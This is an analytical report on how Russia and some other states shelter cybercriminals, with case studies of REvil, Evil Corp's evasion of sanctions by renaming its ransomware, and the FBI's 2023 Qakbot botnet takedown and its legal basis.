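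His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud rather than bribery, since he had taken the money and had not protected anyone. Sherman thinks the FSB may have let him be prosecuted because other criminals might stop believing its promises if an officer could sell protection, fail to deliver it and go unpunished. This is an informed guess, and Sherman lists others, including that Washington asked Moscow to close the group's shops. The conviction proves that one officer in one provincial city sold protection to card thieves for years, but not that his superiors knew or that botnet operators pay in the same way.

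Some hackers work for the state directly. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) collected cases going back to the 1990s and sorted them by how much contact with the state it could show. Its clearest example is Dmitry Dokuchaev, who dealt in stolen card data under the nickname "Forb". The FSB reportedly recruited him by threatening to prosecute him, and he became a major in its cyber unit, Center 18. In 2017 US prosecutors charged him and another FSB officer with paying criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. In other cases Recorded Future found no contact but saw signs that the state was using a criminal's tools. For instance, it thought Russia had probably used Bogachev's GameOver Zeus for espionage. It called the loosest ties tacit agreement. These involve no contact, but a gang's crimes happen to suit the Kremlin and officials look away.

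DanaBot shows how one botnet could serve both crime and espionage. Its alleged developers, two men from Novosibirsk, rented it out for $3,000 to $4,000 a month, and customers used it to steal banking logins and card numbers. It infected about 300,000 computers before authorities in a dozen countries shut it down in May 2025. US prosecutors say a separate "espionage variant" targeted diplomats, armed forces and non-governmental organisations. In January 2020 someone sent emails disguised as a bulletin from international observers in eastern Ukraine, with DanaBot in the attachment.

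Stolen diplomatic documents are worth little to ordinary thieves, so the choice of targets suggests a government customer. Eckel reports that the security company Proofpoint judged the campaigns "likely" meant to serve Russian espionage. No one has published an order from a Russian agency, and no court has tried the two developers. The former hacker who spoke to RFE/RL was not surprised by the arrangement. He said a successful criminal who fears prison looks for a friend of a friend in the security services, and keeps the state happy with a second version of the malware.

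Most operators have no published link to any agency, so the argument that a state protects them rests on its failure to act against them. Recorded Future argues that Russia watches its internet so closely that it could stop these groups if it wanted to. CrowdStrike made the same argument about DanaBot's developers. Inaction is weak evidence when the operator is unknown, because Russian police have no victim reporting the crime to them, no budget for the case and perhaps no suspect's name. It is much stronger evidence once another government has publicly identified the suspect, as with Bogachev.

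### REvil and the limits of protection

The bargain came under pressure in mid-2021. DarkSide had shut down Colonial Pipeline in May, and in July an affiliate of REvil, another Russian-speaking ransomware group, attacked customers of the software company Kaseya. President Joe Biden publicly pressed Vladimir Putin to act. Recorded Future wrote that September that the pressure was having its first effects, as REvil had gone quiet and newer groups were promising not to attack critical infrastructure. Recorded Future also judged that Moscow might restrain hackers for longer in exchange for concessions such as sanctions relief.

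On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 alleged members of REvil. Officers seized 426 million rubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 luxury cars. It was the most visible action Russia had taken against a ransomware group. Eight of the men stayed in custody. Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later, and the cooperation with Washington that had produced the arrests broke down.

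The case that reached court was much smaller than the one the FSB had announced. It dealt mainly with stolen payment cards, and nobody stood trial for the attack on Kaseya's customers. In October 2024 a court in St. Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025 another court in the city sentenced the remaining four men to five years each but released them at once. They had already spent about three and a half years in custody, which was enough because Russian law usually counts a day in pretrial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony.

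The affiliate behind the Kaseya attack was a Ukrainian, Yaroslav Vasinskyi. Polish police arrested him in October 2021, three months before the Russian raids, and Poland extradited him to the United States. In 2024 a US court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months and ordered him to pay more than $16 million. His prison term was more than twice the longest that any of the eight men in Russia received, though the comparison is rough because Vasinskyi admitted to the ransomware attacks and American sentences tend to be long.

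The REvil arrests probably had more to do with diplomacy than with a change of heart about hacking. Moscow was negotiating with Washington over Ukraine and European security that January, and raiding a notorious gang was an easy way to show goodwill. Sherman calls the Western coverage of the supposed shutdown "wildly overhyped". Even so, eight men who had kept their side of the bargain, as far as anyone knows, lost more than three years of their lives because arresting them was briefly useful to their government.

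Russia has also acted against alleged money launderers. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Sergey Ivanov, a Russian who allegedly ran payment services for cybercriminals, and the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex. Within a week Russian investigators announced raids on the same network and nearly 100 detentions. Recorded Future updated its account of the bargain in 2023 and 2025. *Dark Covenant 2.0* dealt largely with the war in Ukraine, which drew criminals and self-described patriotic hackers into attacks that served Russian aims. *Dark Covenant 3.0* described the state as having moved from tolerating criminals to managing them. According to that report, Moscow detains people of little intelligence value, such as those who move the money, when foreign pressure makes an arrest useful, and leaves better connected groups alone.

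That would make protection depend largely on whom an operator knows. The leader of Evil Corp, for example, married the daughter of a former FSB officer. But even a post inside the FSB does not guarantee protection. Russia later charged Dokuchaev and his superior at Center 18 with treason.

### A release in Armenia

A state may sometimes protect an operator even when he is abroad. The ransomware group Black Basta emerged in 2022, partly from the remains of Conti, and used Qakbot among other tools to break into company networks. Its leader went by "GG" and "Tramp". In January 2026 German and Ukrainian police identified him as Oleg Nefedov, a 35-year-old Russian, and put him on international wanted lists.

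Armenian police detained Nefedov in Yerevan in June 2024 at the request of the United States, but he was free within days and went back to Russia. The legal route to extradition was open, since Armenia belongs to the Budapest Convention and its constitution doesn't protect foreigners from extradition. According to Armenian press reports, he was released because the court had not ruled before the 72-hour limit on holding him without an order ran out.

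Nefedov gave his colleagues another explanation. In Black Basta's internal chats, about a year of which leaked in February 2025, he claimed under the name GG that he had called on highly placed officials, who arranged a "green corridor" to get him out. If that is true, Russian officials intervened in a foreign extradition case on behalf of a ransomware boss. But the claim comes only from Nefedov, who had good reason to make it. After the Americans nearly caught him, he needed his staff to believe that he was untouchable and had not made a deal with the FBI. Both explanations could also be true, since a court could easily have delayed the hearing past the deadline as a favour to Moscow.

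Although it is unclear what happened in Yerevan, the episode suggests that a country's closeness to Russia may matter as much as its treaties. Obrezko, who was arrested in Thailand at the request of the United States, had no similar escape route.

### Servers inside the harbor

A safe harbor also shelters machines. When an ordinary hosting company receives a complaint about a customer's server, it checks the server, cuts the customer off, and hands over a copy of the disk if a court orders it. A bulletproof host does none of this, and typically moves the customer to a new address when other networks start blocking the old one. Botnet operators pay more for this service because they would otherwise have to rebuild their command servers every time someone reported them. By 2007 the Russian Business Network had become Russia's largest provider of criminal hosting, and its services included hosting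 botnet command servers, according to Just Security.

Media Land, a company in St. Petersburg, is the best documented recent example. US prosecutors allege that its owner, Alexander Volosovik, advertised on criminal forums under the name "Yalishanda", and that criminals used his servers and those of a sister company, ML.Cloud, to spread malware and ransomware, guess passwords and send fraudulent messages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* reports 42 targeted victims in 21 states, among them banks, schools and hospitals, and losses of more than $62 million.

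A grand jury indicted Volosovik, two associates and the two companies under seal in December 2024. In November 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on all of them, and Australia joined in part. The American sanctions also covered two Media Land subsidiaries, including a data centre business named after Kirishi, a town near St. Petersburg. In July 2026 the EU added its own sanctions, and the United States unsealed the indictment. By then the investigation had lasted seven years, according to *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio. All three people are Russian citizens from St. Petersburg, and neither office has reported an arrest.

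Along with the indictment, Washington offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about associates of the three who have links to a foreign government, or about a government's use of their servers. The offer suggests that Washington suspects a connection to the Russian state but may lack proof. None of the charges alleges such a connection.

Media Land ran servers in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States as well as in Russia, presumably because connections from there to Western victims are faster and draw less suspicion. Finnish or Dutch police can seize the machines in their own countries, but they cannot enter a data centre in Kirishi, and Russia has no obligation to do it for them. A host like this can lose its foreign servers in a day and still keep its owners, customer list and core equipment.

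### China, North Korea and Iran

These three states give some hackers the same safety from foreign courts, but their governments' relationships with those hackers differ. Like Russia, all three had signed but not ratified the UN convention as of October 2026, according to Verdragenbank. None has an extradition treaty with the United States.

China's extradition law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. Some of the hackers the United States accuses in China are government contractors rather than criminals who pay to be tolerated. In September 2024 the FBI took control of a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices and attributed it to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that it said worked for Chinese intelligence. Prosecution in China was unlikely because the state was the company's customer. Yunhe Wang's arrest in Singapore suggests that Chinese citizens who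 run botnets purely for profit have less protection abroad.

North Korea has little need to bargain with hackers, because they work for the state. US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018 over the WannaCry ransomware and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank, and described him as part of a government hacking team. North Korea said that no such person existed.

Iran looks more like Russia. In 2022 the United States charged three Iranians with extorting hundreds of victims for their own profit, and accused Iran's government of giving such criminals a safe haven. The US Treasury linked the men to companies that worked for the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But according to prosecutors, some of the victims were in Iran, which the Russian bargain would not have allowed.

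### Russia's explanation

Russian officials reject the idea that they shelter anyone and blame Washington for the lack of cooperation. After meeting Biden in Geneva in June 2021, Putin said that Russia had answered all twelve American requests about cyberattacks since the start of 2020 but had received no reply to about 80 of its own. Neither side has published the requests, so outsiders cannot check the figures or tell whether the answers were useful. Russian officials also say that the United States closed the joint channel on cybersecurity after the invasion of Ukraine, which left Russian courts without the evidence to try REvil for its ransomware attacks. This may be partly true, since the card charges in the REvil case look like those of prosecutors who had little foreign evidence.

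American investigators describe the years of cooperation differently. Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, said that the bureau would tell the Russians about a suspect, who then vanished and later turned up working for the Russian government. "We basically helped the FSB identify talent," he said, in remarks quoted by Recorded Future. By the mid-2010s the Americans had largely stopped sharing. An American prosecutor with a sealed indictment now has a strong reason not to ask Moscow for help, because the request would reveal the suspect's identity to the FSB. This probably explains some of the American silence that Russia complains about.

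Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Putin also said that Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States did the same. The offer made Russia sound willing, but Article 61 would have prevented him from handing over any Russian citizens, who were the people the Americans wanted.

Since then, Moscow has argued its case in terms of treaties. According to ComNews, Lukyantsev said in November 2026 that the UN convention, once in force, would provide the legal means to destroy the "grey zones" where transnational hacking groups hide. He did not say where those zones were. Just Security objects that Russia needed no treaty to act against criminals on its own territory. The FSB's raids on REvil support this objection, because the FSB carried them out under ordinary Russian law before the UN convention had a text.

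## Evil Corp: sanctions against a protected group

Maksim Yakubets laundered money for the Zeus crew and later led Evil Corp, a Moscow group that ran the Dridex botnet before turning to ransomware. In December 2019 the United States charged him and offered $5 million for information leading to his capture, though he was unlikely ever to leave Russia. The same day, it imposed sanctions that made it unlawful for Americans to pay him or his group. Western governments can rarely name the people who protect Russian hackers, but they have since named a former FSB officer as Evil Corp's protector.

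### From Zeus to Dridex

The fullest official history is the National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024), which draws on police intelligence, security companies and public reporting. By its account, Yakubets probably started in cybercrime around 2007 and was working with Bogachev and Kovalev by 2009. In July of that year, when he was 22, the Zeus crew stole $415,000 from the treasury of Bullitt County, Kentucky. *The FSB's personal hackers* (2019), Yapparova's investigation for the news site Meduza, reports that his friends congratulated him when The Washington Post covered the theft, and that he regretted only that the article had explained the whole scheme.

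After the arrests of 2010, Yakubets joined the Business Club, the Russian-speaking group behind GameOver Zeus. Two other members were Igor Turashev and Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, whose own team specialised in fraudulent bank transfers in Britain. Police took control of GameOver Zeus from Bogachev in June 2014. That month, according to the National Crime Agency, Yakubets, Ryzhenkov and other former members began using Dridex. They coordinated the work through the domain Ev17corp.biz, which gave the new group its name.

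Dridex, an updated version of the program Bugat, arrived in emails with malicious links or attachments. It captured victims' online banking logins, which Evil Corp used to transfer the victims' money to accounts it controlled. Many victims were small companies, which lacked the legal protection that consumers have against theft from their bank accounts. Evil Corp also rented segments of the botnet to affiliates. By 2016 it had collected logins from customers of about 300 banks and other financial institutions in more than 40 countries. *Organization Excels at Niche Branding but Stumbles in Avoiding Enforcement* (Money Laundering News, 2019) quotes a US Treasury statement that put the group's earnings from Dridex at $100 million or more.

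The group was unusually close-knit. Yakubets brought in his brother, two cousins and his father Viktor, who according to the National Crime Agency had a long history of money laundering. Members worked from offices in Moscow cafés and went on holiday together. They set up front companies, employed lawyers and ran networks of "money mules", people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. The agency suggests that this skill at laundering money contributed more to their success than their programming did.

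### An arrest in Cyprus

Andrey Ghinkul, a Moldovan whom US prosecutors described as an administrator of the Dridex botnet, had no such protection. Cypriot police arrested him in August 2015, reportedly while he was on holiday in Paphos. Cyprus extradited him to the United States in 2016, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

The US Justice Department announced Ghinkul's arrest in October 2015, as the FBI and the security company Dell SecureWorks began sinkholing the Dridex botnet. *U.S. Cracks Down on Russian 'Evil Corp' Cybercrime Group* (2019), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, says that after a brief disruption the malware "went right back to stealing money". Ghinkul's colleagues still had the code and the laundering network, and they could infect new computers by sending more emails.

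British authorities told Reuters in 2019 that they had also arrested and convicted eight members of the network. Britain had extradited two of Yakubets's partners in the Zeus thefts to the United States. These arrests took place where local police were willing to act, and the group's leaders seem to have understood the danger. Yapparova found that members preferred to holiday in Sochi or Crimea, where they could not be arrested on American warrants. In August 2016 Yakubets was paying more than a million rubles a week, about $15,800, to stay at Crimea's most expensive resort.

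### Ransomware, a quarrel and the charges

In mid-2017 Evil Corp began using computers infected with Dridex to install BitPaymer, its first ransomware. It chose large or prominent organisations, which could pay far more than a small firm had in its bank account. An indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Series of Ransomware Attacks* (2024) accuses Ryzhenkov of taking part from at least June 2017, but no court has tried the charges. According to FBI data cited in The Insider's *Organizer of hitmen from FSB's Vympel unit, along with six other Russians* (2024), he searched online that summer for information about Bitcoin extortion and ways to delete backups. He also owed money on several small loans.

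Yakubets and Turashev fell out in mid-2019. Turashev led the development of another ransomware, DoppelPaymer, while Yakubets and Ryzhenkov kept the rest of the group and began work on a replacement for BitPaymer. The American sanctions came about six months after the quarrel began and, according to the National Crime Agency, made it worse.

The United States announced criminal charges and sanctions on 5 December 2019. *Assistant Attorney General Brian A. Benczkowski Delivers Remarks* describes the charges. A grand jury in Pittsburgh had indicted Yakubets and Turashev over Bugat and Dridex, and prosecutors in Nebraska separately accused Yakubets over Zeus, which had caused estimated losses of $70 million. The Treasury sanctioned 17 people and seven entities, including Evil Corp, its core members, people who moved its money and companies linked to one member.

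The National Crime Agency had helped with the operation and published photographs of the group's cars. Yakubets's Lamborghini had a number plate that spelled the Russian word for "thief". US officials told Reuters that the charges would end the men's anonymity and make travel harder. John Shier of the security company Sophos thought the odds of a US trial for Yakubets were "probably next to zero."

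### Yakubets's father-in-law

Yakubets held a lavish wedding in 2017 with Alyona Benderskaya, the daughter of Eduard Benderskiy. Her father had served in Vympel, a special forces unit that began in the KGB and now belongs to the FSB, and he later ran security companies and a veterans' organisation under the Vympel name. Journalists at Radio Svoboda and Meduza independently established the family connection in 2019. The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy* (2024) notes that Benderskiy does not appear to hold an official post now.

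The claims about what Benderskiy did for the group are allegations by Western governments. In October 2024 the National Crime Agency said that he had used his contacts to introduce members to intelligence officers, and that after the sanctions of 2019 he provided senior members with security and made sure that Russian authorities left them alone. Britain's stated reason for sanctioning him, published by TCIFSC (2024), the financial regulator of the Turks and Caicos Islands, was that he gave the group "political and physical protection". None of these documents includes the evidence, which may come from intercepted messages or informants that the agencies want to keep secret.

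The governments also accuse the group of spying. The US Treasury alleged in 2019 that Yakubets had been working for the FSB since 2017, had stolen confidential documents for it, and was applying for a licence to handle secret material. Russia's foreign ministry called the accusation a propaganda attack. The National Crime Agency went further in 2024, saying that before 2019 the Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. The agency named no target, date or stolen document. CrowdStrike's *International Authorities Indict, Sanction Additional INDRIK SPIDER Members* (2024), which uses the company's own name for Evil Corp, finds the claim consistent with the company's earlier assessments. But CrowdStrike had supplied intelligence for the operation, so its support is not independent.

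Benderskiy's influence does not explain all of Yakubets's good fortune. According to Yapparova, Russian police searched Yakubets's Moscow flat on 24 November 2010, several years before the marriage. They found him easily because he had used his hacking email address to order a pushchair for his son. Russia passed the results to the Americans but took its own case no further. One former FSB officer told her that hackers in this position usually start to cooperate. If Yakubets did, the marriage strengthened an existing arrangement.

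Evil Corp's protection may also have faced opposition inside the state. Another of Yapparova's sources, a veteran with close ties to the FSB, said that the FSB's K Division, which deals with financial crime, had begun to target Evil Corp and wanted a case big enough to earn someone a promotion. No such case has become public. Western officials told The Record that Evil Corp's closeness to the state was exceptional, so the group is weak evidence of how much help an ordinary operator can expect.

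### How a sanction stops a ransom

A Moscow hacker may own nothing in the United States that the government can freeze. The ban on dealing with him can do far more damage, because it affects his income. If ransomware locks an American manufacturer's files, for example, the company may call its insurer, which brings in negotiators to bargain with the attackers and obtain the cryptocurrency. If the attackers are under sanctions, the manufacturer, the insurer, the negotiators and any bank that handles the money all risk breaking the law.

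The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) explained the rules in its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021), which replaced a version from October 2020. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that did not know, and had no reason to know, whom it was paying. A company can apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC refuses by default. The rules can also affect a foreign company whose payment causes an American bank or person to break them.

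OFAC treats a full and early report to the authorities, and good security measures such as offline backups, as significant points in the payer's favour. A company that has taken these steps is more likely to get a private response, such as a warning letter, than a public fine. The sanctions therefore give victims a reason to talk to the FBI, which gains evidence even when it can't recover the money.

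The advisory cites no case in which OFAC fined a ransomware victim, and a company facing ruin might well accept the risk. Insurers and negotiators have more reason to be careful, because they handle many attacks and need to stay on good terms with regulators. *To HADES and Back* (2022), by Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, says that at least some of these firms refuse to handle payments to groups they know are under sanctions.

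Victims, though, have only a ransom note, a payment address and a sample of the malware to show who attacked them. Someone must link these to Evil Corp before anyone refuses to pay, so Evil Corp could still collect ransoms by hiding the link.

### One program, several names

The group gave up Dridex, which the Treasury had named in its announcement. To get into networks, it switched to SocGholish, a service that infects computers through hacked websites by offering a fake browser update. Mandiant had seen the service used to deliver Dridex before the sanctions. In mid-2020 Evil Corp began attacking companies with a new ransomware, WastedLocker, but the security company NCC Group publicly connected the ransomware to the group that June.

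A month later an attack shut down services run by Garmin, a maker of satellite navigation devices. Sky News reported that Garmin first turned to a specialist firm that refused to negotiate in WastedLocker cases because of the sanctions. Garmin then reportedly paid through another firm, which had argued that the evidence linking Evil Corp to WastedLocker was inconclusive.

WastedLocker disappeared after OFAC issued its first advisory in October 2020. Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw, all closely related programs, followed in quick succession. Mandiant took the timing as a sign that the group was having trouble getting paid, and this is some of the best public evidence that the sanctions hurt Evil Corp. SentinelOne, another security company, concluded in 2022 that the same developer had written all five programs. PayloadBIN took its name from another gang's website, so a victim who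 searched for the name would have found the wrong gang.

Renaming its ransomware could help Evil Corp collect ransoms that US sanctions forbade Americans to pay. The National Crime Agency says that one Phoenix Locker attack produced a payment of $40 million, the largest recorded at that time. The agency does not name the victim, but Bloomberg reported in May 2021 that CNA Financial, a large American insurer, had paid that amount. CNA said that its attackers were not under sanctions and that it had followed OFAC's guidance. No US agency had publicly linked Phoenix Locker to Evil Corp when CNA paid. If the National Crime Agency is right that Evil Corp was behind Phoenix Locker, the $40 million went to a group that had been under US sanctions for more than a year.

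Sanctions from one country also leave gaps. The United States sanctioned Yakubets in 2019, but Britain and Australia did so only in October 2024, according to CrowdStrike. Until then, a British company could probably have paid him lawfully if the payment involved no American person, bank or insurer.

### Borrowing LockBit's name

By 2022 some of Evil Corp's remaining members were using LockBit, ransomware that its owners rented to many unrelated affiliates. Victims that found LockBit on their computers could not tell which affiliate had put it there, so investigators had to study how the attackers had got in and moved around the network.

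Mandiant did this for a group it called UNC2165, which almost always gained access through SocGholish. The group's control servers also overlapped with those that other companies had tied to Evil Corp. Mandiant concluded with high confidence that the group had moved to LockBit, probably to evade sanctions. Mandiant suggested another possible motive: renting finished software cost less than repeatedly rewriting and renaming Hades. It also linked a forum user, with moderate confidence, to both UNC2165 and servers rented out by "Yalishanda", allegedly Volosovik of Media Land.

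LockBit's owners denied any connection to Evil Corp. Cybersecurity Help's *LockBit slams Mandiant's research, tries to distance itself from Evil Corp* quotes their argument that any hacker could use the same publicly available tools. The point is fair, but LockBit had a strong commercial reason to make it. Victims and insurers who believed that a LockBit ransom might end up with Evil Corp could refuse to pay any LockBit affiliate.

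British police took control of LockBit's systems in February 2024, and in October they named Ryzhenkov as the affiliate "Beverley". Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* (2024) reports that police accused him of making more than 60 builds of the ransomware (copies prepared for attacks) and trying to extort at least $100 million. Police did not say how much victims had paid. The American indictment unsealed that day covered only BitPaymer, so prosecutors have not made the LockBit accusation in court. The Insider reports that a judge had issued a warrant for Ryzhenkov in March 2023, but it stayed secret for 18 months while he remained in Russia.

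On the same day, the United States, Britain and Australia announced new sanctions. The American list added Benderskiy, two of his companies, Yakubets's father, Ryzhenkov and Ryzhenkov's brother Sergey.

### Whether the group declined

The National Crime Agency says Evil Corp's success and influence have "dwindled" since late 2019, but it offers no measurement of this, such as the number of victims or the ransoms received each year. It estimates that the group extorted at least $300 million in total but does not separate the amounts from before and after the sanctions. The agency also helped with the 2019 operation, so it has an interest in calling it a success.

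The group probably lost standing. In 2014 it owned a major botnet and rented it to other criminals. By 2022 some of its leading members were renting ransomware from LockBit, which usually kept about a fifth of each ransom. The group had also spent time and money on several programs that it soon had to abandon. The National Crime Agency reports that members closed online accounts and restricted their movements. But Yapparova found that public traces of Yakubets and his colleagues had already stopped after the 2017 wedding, so the sanctions may explain only part of this secrecy.

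Other evidence suggests that the group remained dangerous. The $40 million ransom and Ryzhenkov's attempts to extort $100 million both came after the sanctions. CrowdStrike saw Evil Corp install LockBit at further organisations during 2023 and again in the second quarter of 2024, after the police operation against LockBit. It also saw the group use fake browser updates to gain access to several networks during 2024. Microsoft reported in July 2024 that Evil Corp had begun using a rival service, RansomHub.

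Several other things changed at about the same time. Evil Corp lost Turashev, a leading member, and his associates in the split. Before the sanctions, according to Mandiant, the group had already begun moving from bank theft to ransomware, which earned more. Rented ransomware let many new criminals enter the business. Canada's signals intelligence agency estimated that LockBit alone was responsible for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022, so Evil Corp's market share might have fallen even if its income had not.

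The sanctions did not end Evil Corp's attacks. They very probably made its business more expensive and less reliable, but the available evidence cannot show how much money they cost it. Counting the attacks attributed to the group would not show how well the sanctions worked, because it tried to make its attacks look like someone else's. A lower count could mean that it was attacking less or hiding better.

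The men have had to stay in Russia, but some have done fairly well there. In December 2022 Turashev and his company came third in a hackathon run by the Wagner mercenary group. Germany has wanted him since 2023 over DoppelPaymer. Yakubets has had a job at Russia's National Engineering Corporation, which the US Treasury calls a "cover" for his crimes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russia-based cybercrime group Evil Corp* (2024). One of the corporation's main investors is Igor Chayka, whose father sits on Russia's Security Council.

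Police have continued to arrest lower-level suspects. In May 2025 Moldovan police announced that they had detained a 45-year-old foreigner whom the Netherlands wanted over a DoppelPaymer attack on its national research council. Yakubets was still at large when Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian service, reported on the family again in *Спутники, ракеты, кибербезопасность*, published after December 2025.

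That report is mostly about Benderskiy, whose business interests have grown since the sanctions. He leads a group of investors that rescued a Moscow institute that makes satellite communications equipment, and by December 2025 he chaired its board. He also part-owns Simplity, a company that Russian public bodies hire to test their defences by trying to break in. His wife and several associates part-own a data centre business that, according to its website, serves eight of Russia's thirteen most important banks. Radio Svoboda does not report that Yakubets or other members of Evil Corp work for any of these companies.

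## Qakbot: a botnet seized while its operators stayed free

In August 2023, the FBI and police in six European countries seized servers and money from the operators of Qakbot and took the infected computers out of their control, but announced no arrests. Qakbot was a loader that had given gangs such as Conti and Black Basta access to company networks. Prosecutors say its leader was again collecting ransoms from American companies sixteen months later.

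US prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, then 48, in 2025. He has not stood trial, so his role in Qakbot remains an allegation.

### From bank logins to a share of ransoms

Prosecutors say Gallyamov began developing Qakbot in 2008, though Krebs on Security (2023) dates its first appearance to 2007. For about a decade it was mainly a banking trojan, malware that steals logins for online bank accounts. It could also record keystrokes and spread itself to other computers, according to MalwareTips' *US indicts leader of Qakbot botnet linked to ransomware attacks*, a forum summary of the court documents. From 2019 the operators gave ransomware groups access to the infected computers. In the first half of 2023 Qakbot made up nearly a third of the loaders observed by the security company ReliaQuest, more than any other.

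The operators took a cut of the ransoms and kept records. The FBI found a file called payments.txt on a computer that one of them used. It listed victims, dates and the bitcoin received for each attack. In the Justice Department's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), an FBI agent matches entries in the file with chat messages and with payments on Bitcoin's public ledger. In October 2022, for example, a New York law firm paid a ransom of about 15.6 bitcoin. An associate told a Qakbot operator in a chat that the operator's 10% share was 1.561359 bitcoin, and exactly that amount reached the operator's address the same day.

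A 10% share was common, but the operator received much more from some attacks. In September 2022 the associate started with 143.5 bitcoin, subtracted 12% and halved the rest, which left 63.14 for the operator. The associate swapped two digits in the working, but the result was correct and matched the payment on the ledger.

The file recorded fees from about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. In August 2023 the FBI agent put victims' losses in the tens of millions of dollars. A week later the Justice Department publicly claimed hundreds of millions in damage, without a breakdown.

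The chats, victims' reports and public ledger support one another, so they are strong evidence that ransom money went to the people who ran Qakbot. They are weaker evidence of who those people were, because the published court papers do not explain how investigators concluded that the operator in the chats was Gallyamov.

### Taking over the network

Investigators called the operation Duck Hunt, and the FBI was working on the case well over a year before it acted. In May 2022 a contact agents call "admin" hired an FBI informant to find phone numbers for ransomware victims, including a Chicago law firm whose network Qakbot had infected. The informant supplied an undercover agent's number, and the agent posed as the firm's owner while the callers demanded a ransom. "Admin" paid the informant about $150 in bitcoin, and the FBI traced the payment to a group of addresses that it linked to Qakbot.

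The FBI also got into computers that the operators used, but has not disclosed how. There it found the chats and the payment list. It also learned the encryption keys that the operators used to send orders to the botnet.

The Justice Department (2023) has released the affidavit in which an agent explained to a judge how the FBI would use those keys. Qakbot had three layers of command servers. The lowest layer was made up of victims' computers, which the operators had turned into relays for other bots by installing an extra module. The relays passed messages to rented servers outside the United States, which forwarded them to a single server at the top. Every bot carried a list of 10 to 20 relays and tried to contact them every one to four minutes. The layers hid the top server from anyone who examined an infected PC.

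From 25 August 2023 the FBI took over the network, starting with its relays. It ordered each relay to download a replacement module written by FBI programmers. The new module had a different encryption key, so the operators could no longer communicate with the relays. The FBI then told the relays to send their traffic to its own server, and the other bots reached that server the next time they checked in. Up to that point the operation was a form of sinkholing, but the FBI's server also instructed each bot to download a second file, which uninstalled Qakbot. When the FBI took over GameOver Zeus in 2014, it left owners to remove the malware themselves.

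Because bots checked in so often, a computer that was switched on could receive the file within minutes. The court had given the FBI fourteen days, so a computer that stayed off throughout would have missed it. The file removed only Qakbot, not any other programs that ransomware gangs had already used it to install.

The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the FBI had identified over 700,000 infected computers. According to the affidavit, agents counted every computer with an active infection at any time between September 2022 and mid-June 2023, about 200,000 of them in the United States, so some owners had presumably cleaned or replaced their machines by the August takedown. The department did not say how many computers had run the uninstaller, but Krebs on Security put the number at tens of thousands on the day of the announcement.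 The authorities also seized more than 50 servers and recovered over 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials, which they gave to websites where people can check whether theirs are included.

### Permission to change strangers' computers

An American judge can normally approve a search only within the judge's own district. Since 2016, federal Rule 41(b)(6)(B) has made an exception for attacks like botnets, letting one judge approve a remote search of computers elsewhere if criminals have damaged them and they are in at least five districts. The FBI agent argued that a Qakbot infection was itself damage, because the malware had impaired the data and programs on each machine, and named ten districts with infected computers.

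The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that a warrant must also describe the place agents will search. The Qakbot warrant covered any machine in the United States that had Qakbot installed and was in contact with the botnet's servers, instead of listing 200,000 computers.

Deleting software is harder to fit into the rule. As quoted in another Justice Department affidavit, it lets agents search computers and seize or copy information on them. The Qakbot warrant barred agents from altering the computers' functions except as the affidavit provided, and the affidavit provided for the uninstaller. So the authority to remove the malware depended on a judge accepting the FBI's account of a file the FBI had written and tested. No computer owner appears to have challenged this in court.

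The FBI had used the same rule before. In February 2021, an agent applied to a court in North Carolina for a warrant to search computers infected with Emotet (Newman, 2021, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*).

Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) objected that a five-page warrant gave little justification for searching so many people's computers. This is a little unfair, because the FBI gave its reasons in the accompanying twelve-page affidavit. Techdirt's concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss. It quoted an unnamed FBI source as saying that victims would not learn that their devices had been infected or fixed. The FBI had asked the court only to delay notice for 30 days after it finished collecting data, so that the operators would not hear of the plan and destroy evidence. It recorded the IP addresses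 of infected machines so that it could notify their users. The Justice Department's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware* reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit security group, sent data on past infections to 201 national response teams and to the owners of affected networks. Those organisations may not have warned everyone with an infected PC.

The warrant covered only computers in the United States, but the FBI expected bots throughout the world to download its file. The affidavit does not mention any legal authority for the half a million machines outside the country. Police in the six partner countries could have approved the removal under their own laws, but the infections probably reached far beyond those countries. Victims were unlikely to complain about losing Qakbot, but a government might reasonably object to the FBI changing its citizens' computers without asking.

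### The wallets

Agents found information about the operators' cryptocurrency wallets in a file called license.txt, in a folder where Windows normally stores system updates. Anyone who has a wallet's "seed phrase", a list of words, can usually restore the wallet and move the money. The FBI told the court that it could seize the cryptocurrency online without help from any company, which suggests that the file contained seed phrases or keys.

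The FBI asked to empty 20 wallets, and agents took more than 170 bitcoin, then worth about $26,000 each. Another $4 million or so was in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. Prosecutors say Gallyamov kept these on hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys offline. Police don't need the owner's keys to freeze stablecoins, because the companies that issue them can block them at a given address. Bitcoin has no issuer that can do this. The government froze the stablecoins on 25 August 2023 and obtained them later, some only after a warrant in July 2024.

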